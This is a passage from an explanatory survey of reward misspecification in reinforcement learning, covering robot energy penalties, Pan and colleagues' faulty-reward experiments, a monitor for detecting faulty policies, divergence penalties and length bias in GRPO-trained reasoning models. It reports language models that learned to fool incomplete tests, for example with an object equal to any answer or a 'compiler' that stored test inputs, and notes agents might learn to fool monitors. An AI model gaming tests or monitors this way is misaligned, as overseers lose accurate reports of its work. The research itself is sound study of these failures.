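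An energy charge can make a robot look efficient by discouraging it from doing the task. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) therefore compares energy use only between attempts that climbed the same number of steps. Raising the weight of the energy charge from 0 to 8 reduced the energy used to climb one step from 740 to 505 joules, but made the robot less reliable. The researchers chose a weight of 4 for the real robot, which cleared both steps of a test course in eight of ten trials.

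### Charging once the robot can walk

A robot may also learn to stand still early in training, when it is charged for effort but hasn't yet learned how to get any reward. Seyde and colleagues tested this by rewarding only clear success and adding a charge for effort. Ordinary controllers learned to avoid the charge and never solved the tasks. Controllers restricted to full power solved them because they couldn't save effort and so kept exploring. The robot that Fu and colleagues trained first learned to stand still and only later to walk. Its speed reward increased with every small step forward, whereas the maize agents had to wait months for a harvest and learned to apply nothing.

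One solution is to introduce the charge gradually. Kordos and colleagues raised the energy charge from zero over 12,000 rounds of training, so the air–ground robot first learned to move without one. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method that adjusts the charge for effort during training to balance saving effort against the other goals of walking.

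Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, replaced the fixed energy penalty with a cap on energy use. Their robot, BRUCE, is a 70-cm, 4.8-kg humanoid. They first tried nine fixed penalty weights, the highest a hundred times the lowest. Low weights saved little energy, and high ones made the robot unstable and prone to falls. They then set a cap of 60 joules for 24 seconds of walking at 0.1 m/s and let the training algorithm adjust the weight, which started at zero, rose while the robot was over the cap and fell when it was under.

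On the real robot, the policy trained with an energy cap used 1.75 watts on average, compared with 3.91 for one trained with a fixed energy penalty and 9.12 for a conventional controller. Power varied a lot between runs, but the robot also walked with straighter knees and lighter steps, which the reward did not specify. In principle, a fixed penalty equal to the algorithm's final one should favour much the same policy. The gradual increase in the penalty may therefore have mattered as much as its final value, because the robot could learn to balance before it had to save energy.

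To choose the cap, Huang and colleagues tested values from 20 to 100 joules and took the lowest that let the robot learn to walk about as quickly and steadily as it did with a fixed energy penalty. Joules are easier to reason about than reward weights, but the right cap depends on the task. They set it at 80 joules for 0.2 m/s, and they suggest raising it for stairs, where a robot has to lift its feet higher.

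### Letting language models design the reward

Language models can now write reward functions for robots. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) cites Eureka, a system whose automatically written rewards matched or beat human-designed ones on walking and object-handling tasks. In the paper's own case study, an AI agent found reward terms in published code for four-legged robots, adapted them and tuned their weights.

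Choosing the weights remains difficult. *MAPL* (2026) argues that language models have a limited grasp of numerical reward values, so rewards for complex robot tasks still need repeated revision and a lot of manual tuning. A language model may therefore include an energy charge in a walking reward but set it too low to change the gait or so high that the robot stands still.

*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 to propose the form of the rules that a good gait should follow. It uses recordings of expert movement to set the numbers in those rules and to remove rules that the experts repeatedly break. All tests of the method so far have been in simulation.

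## Traffic, epidemic and glucose control under faulty rewards, as agents grow more capable

In most of the crop and robot experiments, researchers kept the learning method fixed and changed which inputs reduced the agent's reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead wrote nine faulty rewards and trained increasingly capable agents on each, keeping the reward fixed. In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true objective, and in four of those five the decline was sudden.

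### Four simulators and nine faulty rewards

In the traffic simulator, most cars follow a standard model of human driving and the agent controls the acceleration of a few others. In the epidemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent sees each day's test results and can tighten, relax or keep a five-stage set of social-distancing rules. In the glucose simulator, the agent doses insulin every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is River Raid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies.

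Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of faulty reward. The first includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights, for example by penalising acceleration too lightly. The second measures the wrong quantity, such as average speed when the aim is short journeys. The third has too narrow a scope. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

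| Environment and true objective | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | Did larger networks lower the true score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short journeys, little acceleration | Charges too little for acceleration | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Charges too little for changing lanes | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Quantity | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
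| Epidemic: health, economy, political cost | Charges too little for illness | Weights | No |
| Epidemic | Charges nothing for political cost | Quantity | Yes, suddenly |
| River Raid: points, with smooth movement | Charges too little for movement | Weights | No |
| River Raid: points | Rewards survival and charges for shooting | Quantity | No |
| Glucose: low cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost | Quantity | Yes, gradually |

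Omitting a cost gives it a weight of zero, so the missing political cost could also count as a wrong weight. Setting a penalty too low did harm in one of four cases, while measuring the wrong quantity did harm in three of four. This fits the crop results, where a roughly correct price prevented the worst overuse, but eight cases are too few to establish a rule.

Among the rewards that measured the wrong quantity, the only harmless one penalised something the true objective did not. In River Raid, the agent lost reward for every shot, although the true objective was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and earned more points for passing checkpoints. However, some agents exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game runs on, which counts as surviving without shooting.

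### A sudden change on the on-ramp

The clearest failure occurred where cars join a highway from an on-ramp. The true objective was a short average journey time, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to park their car on the ramp. Highway traffic no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose, but the average journey took much longer because the people on the ramp never arrived.

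Some made-up numbers show why stopping earns a higher reward. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, everyone averages 18 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 cars travel at 20 and the average is 19. Over one kilometre, every car takes 56 seconds if the ramp car merges. If it stops, the other 19 take 50 seconds, but if it waits ten minutes, the average journey time rises to about 78 seconds. The average journey time increases without limit the longer the car waits, while the stationary car never lowers the average speed by more than a twentieth.

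In general, stopping raises the average speed if the share of cars it holds back (5% here) is smaller than the share of speed lost to merging (10% here). The unpriced input is the time of the people on the ramp, and the agent earns more reward by using more of it. Merging becomes the better choice in this example only if the designer subtracts more than 1 metre per second from the average whenever a car stands on the ramp.

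Pan and colleagues call this kind of jump a phase transition, by analogy with physics. A designer who saw only the smaller networks would have had little warning of it. One possible reason the change is sudden is that a car that hesitates on the ramp and then merges slowly also holds up the highway, so it scores worse than a car that merges briskly or one that never merges. A learner that improves in small steps may therefore keep merging, while a more capable one finds the higher-scoring strategy of never merging.

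### Restrictions and insulin

In the epidemic simulator, the proxy reward included infections and the severity of restrictions but not their political consequences. The larger network tightened restrictions much earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the proxy score improved. The true score fell because the agent imposed strict restrictions while few people were visibly ill, which Pan and colleagues say could provoke unrest.

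Someone who cares only about health and the economy would call this good policy. The verdict depends on how much political cost should count, and the agent could not learn that from its reward.

The glucose case is even more open to dispute. The proxy measured the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and Pan and colleagues took the true objective to be the expected cost of treatment, as it might be for a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger network's treatment cost more overall.

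In the earlier experiment, leaving the price of insulin out of the reward led to heavier use. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with the objectives reversed. The patient's health was the true objective, and the proxy put too much weight on saving money on insulin. Their agent gave dangerously little insulin and let blood sugar move far outside the healthy range.

### Larger networks, longer training, finer actions and better information

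Pan and colleagues mainly varied network size, scaling the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks are not always more capable, so they also tested three other kinds of capability, each in one environment.

| Change | Environment | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | All four | Generally rises | Falls in five of nine cases |
| Longer training | River Raid, movement undercharged | Rises | Rises at first, then falls |
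| Finer control of acceleration | Traffic | Stays about the same | Falls |
| More testing for infection | Epidemic, political cost omitted | Stays about the same | Falls slightly |

The River Raid result shows that a problem can go unnoticed when capability is measured in only one way. Penalising movement too little did no harm as networks grew, but it did as training continued.

Finer control and better information lowered the true score without raising the proxy. These agents seem more like the maize agents, which were indifferent to how much free nitrogen they used, than like the agent that stopped on the on-ramp, which clearly earned reward by doing so. If they really were indifferent, adding a small penalty for the missing term could have been enough to change their behaviour, while the on-ramp agent would need a larger one.

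Pan and colleagues varied the resolution of the actions by rounding the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Smaller steps give the agent more possible behaviours, including more ways to exploit a missing cost. The same applies to an agent that uses up an input. On the toy maize field, an agent limited to 40 kg steps picks a dose of 200 kg whether it pays full or half price for nitrogen. With 1 kg steps, it picks 183 kg at full price and 192 kg at half price, so the pricing error affects the dose.

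The action limit matters far more than the step size. An agent limited to 1 kg of nitrogen a day could apply at most 156 kg in a 156-day season, so it couldn't overfertilise the toy field even if nitrogen were free. With the actual limit of 160 kg a day, an agent whose reward omits the price of nitrogen could apply tonnes of it.

### Detecting a faulty policy

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could detect a faulty policy without seeing the true score, which may be hard to measure in practice. They gave the monitor a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results. For the on-ramp problem, this network had one hidden layer of four units.

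The monitor runs the unknown policy and pauses at regular intervals. At each pause, it calculates each policy's probability of choosing each action in that situation and measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. It then takes the average or range of these distances and treats a high value as a sign of trouble.

One of the researchers labelled 74 policies as acceptable or problematic based on their true scores. Each percentage below is the chance that the monitor gives a random problematic policy a higher value than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The average column uses Jensen–Shannon distance, and the range column uses Hellinger distance.

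| Faulty reward | Problematic policies | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, narrow scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, average speed | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

No monitor worked on every task. The average distance did no better than guessing on the epidemic, perhaps because the faulty policies differed from the trusted one mainly on the few days they tightened the rules early. The samples are also small. The 88.1% for the epidemic means the monitor ranked 37 of 42 pairs correctly.

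The monitor only detects whether a policy differs from the trusted one, so it could also flag a better one. If developers used its output in training, the agent might learn to fool it. Pan and colleagues therefore say such detectors would need to withstand an agent optimising against them.

### A penalty for leaving familiar behaviour

Few of the faulty rewards were absurd. Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true scores were positively correlated in every case they checked except average speed on the on-ramp. The correlation was weaker after training but often still high.

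Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking using this kind of correlation, r, which they measure under a base (or reference) policy. If that policy imitates human drivers, even average speed counts as a valid proxy, because faster traffic normally means shorter journeys. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation provides little information about what happens if a car does.

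Their remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from the reference policy. It maximises:

proxy return − λ × √χ², where λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The penalty is weaker if the proxy is more closely correlated with the true reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there:

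χ² = average of (frequency under the new policy ÷ frequency under the reference policy) − 1

The average is over what the new policy does, so behaviour that is rare under the reference policy carries a large penalty. Suppose cars stand still on the ramp 1% of the time under the reference policy and 50% under the new one. If nothing else differs, √χ² is about 4.9. If the reference figure were 0.01%, √χ² would be about 50. For the same change in the reference figure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which developers commonly use when training chatbots, would rise only from 1.6 to 3.9.

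Laidlaw and colleagues proved a minimum for the change in true reward, measured in standard deviations under the reference policy:

change in true reward ≥ (change in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

For example, if r is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the minimum is −0.25, so the formula no longer rules out a loss. The formula also doesn't cover policies that do things the reference policy never does.

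They tested the penalty on three of Pan and colleagues' environments. These are median true scores over five training runs, using the penalty strength that worked best in each case:

| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| Proxy with a penalty on unusual actions | −1,290 | −12.20 | −73,400 |
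| Proxy with a penalty on reaching unusual situations | −1,150 | −10.24 | −47,600 |
| Trained on the true reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

The best penalty prevented the disasters in all three environments. Training on the true reward improved on the reference policy, and the penalty achieved about 85% of that improvement in traffic and glucose control but only about 21% in the epidemic.

Penalising unusual actions alone did not help the glucose patient. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks much like the reference policy, but the small differences add up and move the patient's blood sugar far from normal. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that no penalty based only on differences between actions can guarantee an improvement in general. Pan and colleagues' monitor also compares actions, so it could miss the same slow drift.

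The strength of the penalty mattered a lot. In traffic, a penalty at a quarter of the best strength gave a median of −54,350, almost as bad as no penalty. At half the best strength, the median was −1,350, but results varied so widely that some runs must have failed badly. Laidlaw and colleagues found the best strength by looking at the true score, which a designer usually can't do. The formula for λ offers some guidance, but it requires an estimate of r.

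Penalising unfamiliar behaviour should work best against indifferent overuse of an unpriced input, where the agent gains little from the excess. No farmer spreads 20,000 kg of nitrogen on a hectare, and doing so earned the maize agent almost nothing, so even a weak penalty would have favoured an ordinary dose. But the same penalty can preserve existing waste. Irrigating by the Florida production guide used more than three times as much water as the agent that paid full prices, and an agent held close to that guide would have saved less water.

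Later researchers tried to improve the guarantee and rely less on the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the example with r at 0.8 and χ² at 1, their formula guarantees a gain of 0.8 standard deviations instead of 0.5. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* corrects the proxy using comparisons between pairs of runs, mainly by lowering rewards that are too high. This method beat the reference policy in every environment, and did at least as well as the competing methods even when the reference policy was random. But the comparisons came from a noisy version of the true reward, not from people.

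### Capability and reward hacking in language models

The 2022 pattern has held in experiments that train larger models on the same faulty reward, but not as a general rule across released models.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. Three tricks could fool the tests, including returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters fooled the tests in 8% of its attempts, one with 7 billion in 48% and one with 14 billion in 65%. As the largest model trained, its pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%.

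Beigi and colleagues describe the effect of size as threshold-like, but three sizes are too few to show how sudden the change is. All the models also had the same training budget, so the smallest may have needed more training to discover the tricks.

They did find an earlier warning than Pan and colleagues' monitor could give. They showed the model a fixed set of cheating programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether incomplete tests would accept it and why. About 40 training steps before it began to cheat regularly, the model became good at answering all three questions. Switching to complete tests reduced cheating from 40% to 3% of attempts, but the model could still explain the tricks. When the incomplete tests returned, it was cheating regularly again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

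*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite relationship with capability. Coding agents were given 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones. Even the strongest models still had a gap between the two scores, and further rounds of revision did not reliably remove it. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

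Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. Some agents did cheat, including one whose 2,900-line "compiler" just stored the test inputs. But a weak model may also fail the hidden tests because it tried to build the whole program and couldn't. Counting those failures as hacking would make weaker models look more prone to it than they are.

Beigi and colleagues trained their models on the faulty reward itself, as Pan and colleagues did with their agents, so greater capability helped the models exploit it. Zhao and colleagues instead tested finished models, and a more capable one is better both at doing the task properly and at finding shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives some evidence that training affects how often models take shortcuts, independently of their size. Two DeepSeek models share a 671-billion-parameter base. The one trained mainly on example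 answers took illegitimate shortcuts in 0.6% of test runs, and the one trained by reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%, though their training differed in other ways too.

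## Reasoning models trained with no charge for length

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model writes many tokens of working before it answers, and each one takes computing time. If the reward depends only on the answer, tokens are an unpriced input.

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning on a model that had previously learned only to continue text. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the reward for each response was:

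reward = accuracy + format

A program checked accuracy by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. The model received the format reward just for putting its working between set markers. The average response grew steadily longer during training, and the model used hundreds to thousands of tokens to work through a problem. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

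The model also lost no reward by taking longer to answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the return for this kind of training as the sum of rewards with no discounting, so a right answer earns as much after 30,000 tokens as after 300. Discounting would have penalised length. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per token, a right answer would be worth 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.37 after 10,000.

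Three things could explain the growth. Longer reasoning may raise accuracy and so earn more reward. Because the reward function does not penalise extra tokens, nothing discourages reasoning that adds little. The formula that turns rewards into changes to the model may also favour long responses.

### Does longer reasoning earn more reward?

DeepSeek limited responses to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and then doubled the limit. Both length and accuracy jumped at that point, which suggests that some of the extra tokens were useful, like the extra water that grew more maize in Florida. But part of the jump may have come from responses that the old limit would have cut off. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out that a response that hits the limit gets no reward even if its reasoning is sound.

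Researchers who rewarded length directly got longer responses but not better ones. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), a length reward made a model's responses much longer while its accuracy stayed about the same. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tried several ways to encourage length, and accuracy suffered with all but one, which rewarded reasoning actions instead of length. A length reward reinforces filler as much as useful reasoning, so these experiments don't rule out that a model can benefit from longer responses it learns to produce without such a reward.

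DeepSeek also reported that its model began to write "wait" and reconsider its working more often. Liu and colleagues found that the model already did this before any reinforcement learning. This kind of reflection was more frequent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, but it was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

### How GRPO works

DeepSeek trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In the version that Liu and colleagues analysed, each update has five steps:

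1. The model writes a group of responses to one question. DeepSeek used groups of 16.
2. A checker gives each response a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Training makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on how much the update can gain from changing any one token's probability.
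5. The formula divides each response's total by its number of tokens, then averages over the group.

The fifth step creates the length bias. Suppose half the responses in a group are right. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right responses have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. The table shows how strongly training pushes each token, before the averaging over the group:

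| Response | Divided by its own length | Divided by a fixed 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.0001 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.0001 |
| Right, 10,000 tokens | +0.0001 | +0.0001 |

If two wrong responses both earn a reward of zero and one is ten times as long, GRPO discourages each token of the longer one only a tenth as strongly. Training therefore favours longer responses when the answer is wrong and shorter ones when it is right. The reward here does not depend on length, so this bias comes from the training formula.

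### Removing the length bias

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected method, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of by the response's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on competition maths with GRPO and, separately, with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer at first under both methods. Under GRPO they kept growing even as the reward levelled off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter without reducing overall performance. Because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

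Liu and colleagues found the same bias in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older training method. The published formula for PPO doesn't divide by response length, but the code did. They suspect programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every text fills a window of the same size.

It is unclear how much this bias contributed to the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's response length. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, though the training code may have differed.

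Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, go further and attribute longer responses mainly to the way GRPO spreads credit over tokens. On an arithmetic puzzle, wrong answers became much longer under GRPO while right answers grew only slightly. When they trained the same model only on its right answers, lengths stayed roughly constant, but the model solved 54% of the puzzles, compared with 71% under GRPO. Leaving out the wrong answers removes the length bias but also everything the model could learn from its mistakes, so this experiment can't show that the extra length was useless.

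The correction also made little difference to the conclusions of *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which compared a copy of a model trained only on its right answers with a copy trained only on its wrong ones. With responses limited to 8,192 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 3.8 points for the first copy and 5.3 for the second. With the length bias removed, it fell by 3.7 and 4.9 points, so the copy trained on wrong answers still depended more on long responses. This suggests that the bias isn't the only reason such models use more tokens, though it doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who measured the length of wrong answers.

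### When free tokens are not overused

Some models don't write longer responses even when the reward has no penalty for length. *Rank-R1* (2025) trained models to rank documents with GRPO and found that their responses did not grow noticeably longer, perhaps because the task needs little reasoning and the models had already learned to follow instructions. The models in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* became more accurate while their responses first got shorter and then stabilised in length. In Xiao, Gan and colleagues' *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), vision-language models trained only with reinforcement learning wrote between 20% less and 10% more than before training.

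The starting point probably matters. The maize agents started from heavy random doses, whereas a language model starts from the response lengths it learned from human text or earlier training. If length doesn't affect the reward, training is unlikely to change them much. Responses that do grow can still level off well below the limit. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* describes one model whose responses settled at about 9,000 tokens under a limit of 24,000, and another whose responses settled at about 5,000 under a limit of 16,000.

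A model trained with GRPO also learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward, because their advantages are all zero. Mu and colleagues had a model answer each question in two popular training sets eight times. For more than half the questions in each set, the eight responses were all correct or all incorrect. When length doesn't affect the reward, training on questions a model always gets right can't teach it to pad or shorten its answers.

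Training settings can reverse the trend towards longer responses. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained a small model in two runs, without penalising length in either. When they updated the model many times on each batch of responses, both response length and test scores fell. When they made only one update per batch, length rose throughout training and scores stayed stable.

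Response length also depends on the difficulty of the training questions. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on geometry problems and found that hard problems lengthened its responses significantly but improved accuracy only marginally, while easy problems shortened its responses and still improved accuracy. They attribute this to GRPO's division by length, since a model gives more wrong answers to hard problems and the formula penalises wrong answers less when they are long.

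That explanation seems incomplete, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. If 2 of 16 responses are right, each right one has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38, so the right and wrong responses have equal total weight. Hard problems may also need more reasoning.

### Two ways to charge for length

A flat price per token would discourage long reasoning equally on every question, including those that need it. Researchers have therefore designed charges that depend on the question. RLOO-LP, one of the methods that Nohara and colleagues tested, compares a right answer with other right answers to the same question:

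reward = 1 − α × S((length − average length) ÷ standard deviation) if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the charge. Suppose right answers to a question average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and α is 0.2. A right answer then earns 0.95 at 3,000 tokens, 0.90 at 4,000 and 0.85 at 5,000. The charge can't exceed α, so with α below 1 a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. But the charge also levels off, so answers of 10,000 and 20,000 tokens both earn about 0.80. Wrong answers carry no charge for length.

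Another method, ALP, charges more on easy questions:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − β × length × share of answers to the question that are right

The share is never less than 1 divided by the group size, so answers receive a small length penalty even on questions the model never gets right. With β at 0.00001 and groups of 16, a 10,000-token answer loses 0.1 on a question the model always gets right and about 0.006 on one it never gets right. As printed, the formula applies the penalty to wrong answers as well as right ones.

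GRPO can magnify the effect of a small length penalty. If a model gives two right answers of 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, ALP rewards them with 0.97 and 0.95. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this gap into advantages of 1 and −1, and the advantages would be the same if β were a hundred times smaller. On questions that a model always gets right, the size of the penalty therefore hardly matters in GRPO, as long as there is one. It does matter in Dr. GRPO, which leaves out this division.

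In this example, training discourages the 5,000-token answer even though it is correct. A third method, DRPO, avoids this by encouraging all correct answers but giving shorter ones more weight.

Leaving long answers out of the training data may not be an effective substitute for penalising length. Nohara and colleagues tried a method that generates 16 responses and trains on only the 8 shortest. Responses got longer than with no length control, contrary to what the method's designers had reported. This may be because a model can't learn to avoid long wrong answers if it never trains on them.

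### An intermediate length worked best

Nohara and colleagues then trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths and measured accuracy on four maths tests. They used all three types of penalty on a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and only ALP on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. They also tested the DeepSeek-derived model on programming.

In many cases, accuracy rose with average response length, peaked and then levelled off or fell. The effect was largest for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best version trained with a charge for length answered 24.7% of questions correctly using about 6,600 tokens, while the version trained without one answered 19.5% correctly using over 12,000. The version without a charge therefore used more computation and also did worse on accuracy, which was what its reward measured.

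GRPO's length bias can't fully explain those 12,000 tokens. The training without a length penalty used a different formula, which gives every token in a group the same weight however long its response is, so it didn't favour long wrong answers as GRPO does.

Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, because the version trained without a charge for length matched or slightly exceeded the best version trained with one. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four tests, accuracy rose with length over nearly the whole range for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the smaller and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger.

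The pattern remained when the researchers gave every version the same computing time, so the shortest responses didn't do badly just because the model had processed fewer tokens in training. It also remained when they doubled the length limit during testing, so the longest responses didn't do badly just because the limit cut them off.

Each accuracy figure for AIME averages 64 answers per problem. Mu and colleagues found that averages over 64 attempts at AIME 2024 with another small model varied by less than one point, so the five-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance variation in the sampled answers. The gap may still be an overestimate, because 24.7% is the best result from several strengths of length penalty. Another training run with the same settings could also give a different result.

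### Better common answers, more scattered samples

Nohara and colleagues explain the decline by looking at how a model's answers to the same question vary. They measure mode accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, and mode leakage, the average share of its answers that differ from the most common one.

The following made-up example has two questions:

| | Question A | Question B | Accuracy | Mode accuracy | Mode leakage |
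|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 90% right | 20% right, 60% share one wrong answer | 55% | 50% | 25% |
| Longer reasoning | 60% right | 40% right, wrong answers all differ | 50% | 100% | 50% |

With longer reasoning, the right answer becomes the most common one on both questions, but a single attempt is less likely to be right. Similarly, in the experiments, mode accuracy kept rising at lengths where ordinary accuracy had levelled off or fallen, while the answers became more scattered.

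Very short reasoning can also scatter answers, because the model hasn't settled on any one of them. In three of the four cases that Nohara and colleagues examined most closely, answers were least scattered at an intermediate length. The measurements show how accuracy is lost, but not why more reasoning should make more attempts go wrong.

The best length may therefore depend on how people use the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. For someone who can run several attempts, longer reasoning may still be worthwhile at lengths where it makes a single attempt worse. A length penalty tuned for single answers would then be too high for that person.

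### When the reward itself favours length

Some rewards encourage a model to write more. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about speech, music and other sounds. Another AI model judged the trained model's reasoning against a list of criteria that became harder as training progressed. Longer reasoning can satisfy more criteria, so extra tokens earned reward even if they were redundant or described sounds that weren't there.

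To counter this, the researchers added a length term to the reward:

reward = accuracy and format + 0.5 × share of criteria met (weighted by importance) + δ × (1 − length ÷ reference length)

With δ at 0.15, they report that reasoning settled at a stable length, without collapsing or growing indefinitely. The table shows accuracy on three tests:

| Training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
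| Plain GRPO, no criteria or length charge | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| Criteria, no length charge | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| Criteria, δ = 0.10 | 77.7% | 66.1% | 65.6% |
| Criteria, δ = 0.15 | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| Criteria, δ = 0.20 | 77.2% | 64.4% | 64.7% |

The length penalty improved accuracy by about one point at best, and not at all at δ = 0.20. MMAU and MMAR have only 1,000 questions each, so differences this small could be due to chance. The criteria made a larger difference.

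DeepSeek guarded against a similar problem when it trained DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. For general questions, it used a reward model trained on pairs of better and worse responses. DeepSeek kept the better and worse responses at comparable lengths so that the reward model wouldn't learn to give higher scores to longer ones.

### Charging too much

Doubling the price of nitrogen did the simulated maize farms little harm, but a high penalty on tokens can remove reasoning that a model needs. Suppose a model gets a hard question right 5% of the time if it answers at once and 12% of the time after 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning would add 0.07 to the expected reward, but a flat penalty of 0.00001 per token would subtract 0.10. The model would therefore get a higher reward by answering at once, like the robot that stands still to save energy. ALP with β = 0.00001 would subtract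 only 0.012, so reasoning would still increase the reward.

Mu and colleagues limited response length during training and also charged for length, but only on questions that the model got right at least three-quarters of the time. With both the charge and a limit of 8,192 tokens, responses on four maths tests became 26% shorter and accuracy stayed close to the original. The limit alone shortened them by only 6%. With the charge and a limit of 4,096 tokens, average accuracy fell by about two points. On MATH-500, the easiest of the four tests, responses became 40% shorter and accuracy fell from 87.3% to 83.6%.

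Xiao and colleagues adjusted the reward to the question, encouraging either brief or detailed reasoning. They compared their model, FAST, with the model it started from and with R1-OneVision, which had first learned to copy long reasoning from a stronger model. These are the results on geometry problems:

| Model | Easy: accuracy | Easy: tokens | Hard: accuracy | Hard: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
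| Starting model | 72.7% | 318 | 5.5% | 412 |
| R1-OneVision | 69.5% | 623 | 10.2% | 835 |
| FAST | 78.2% | 189 | 12.3% | 304 |

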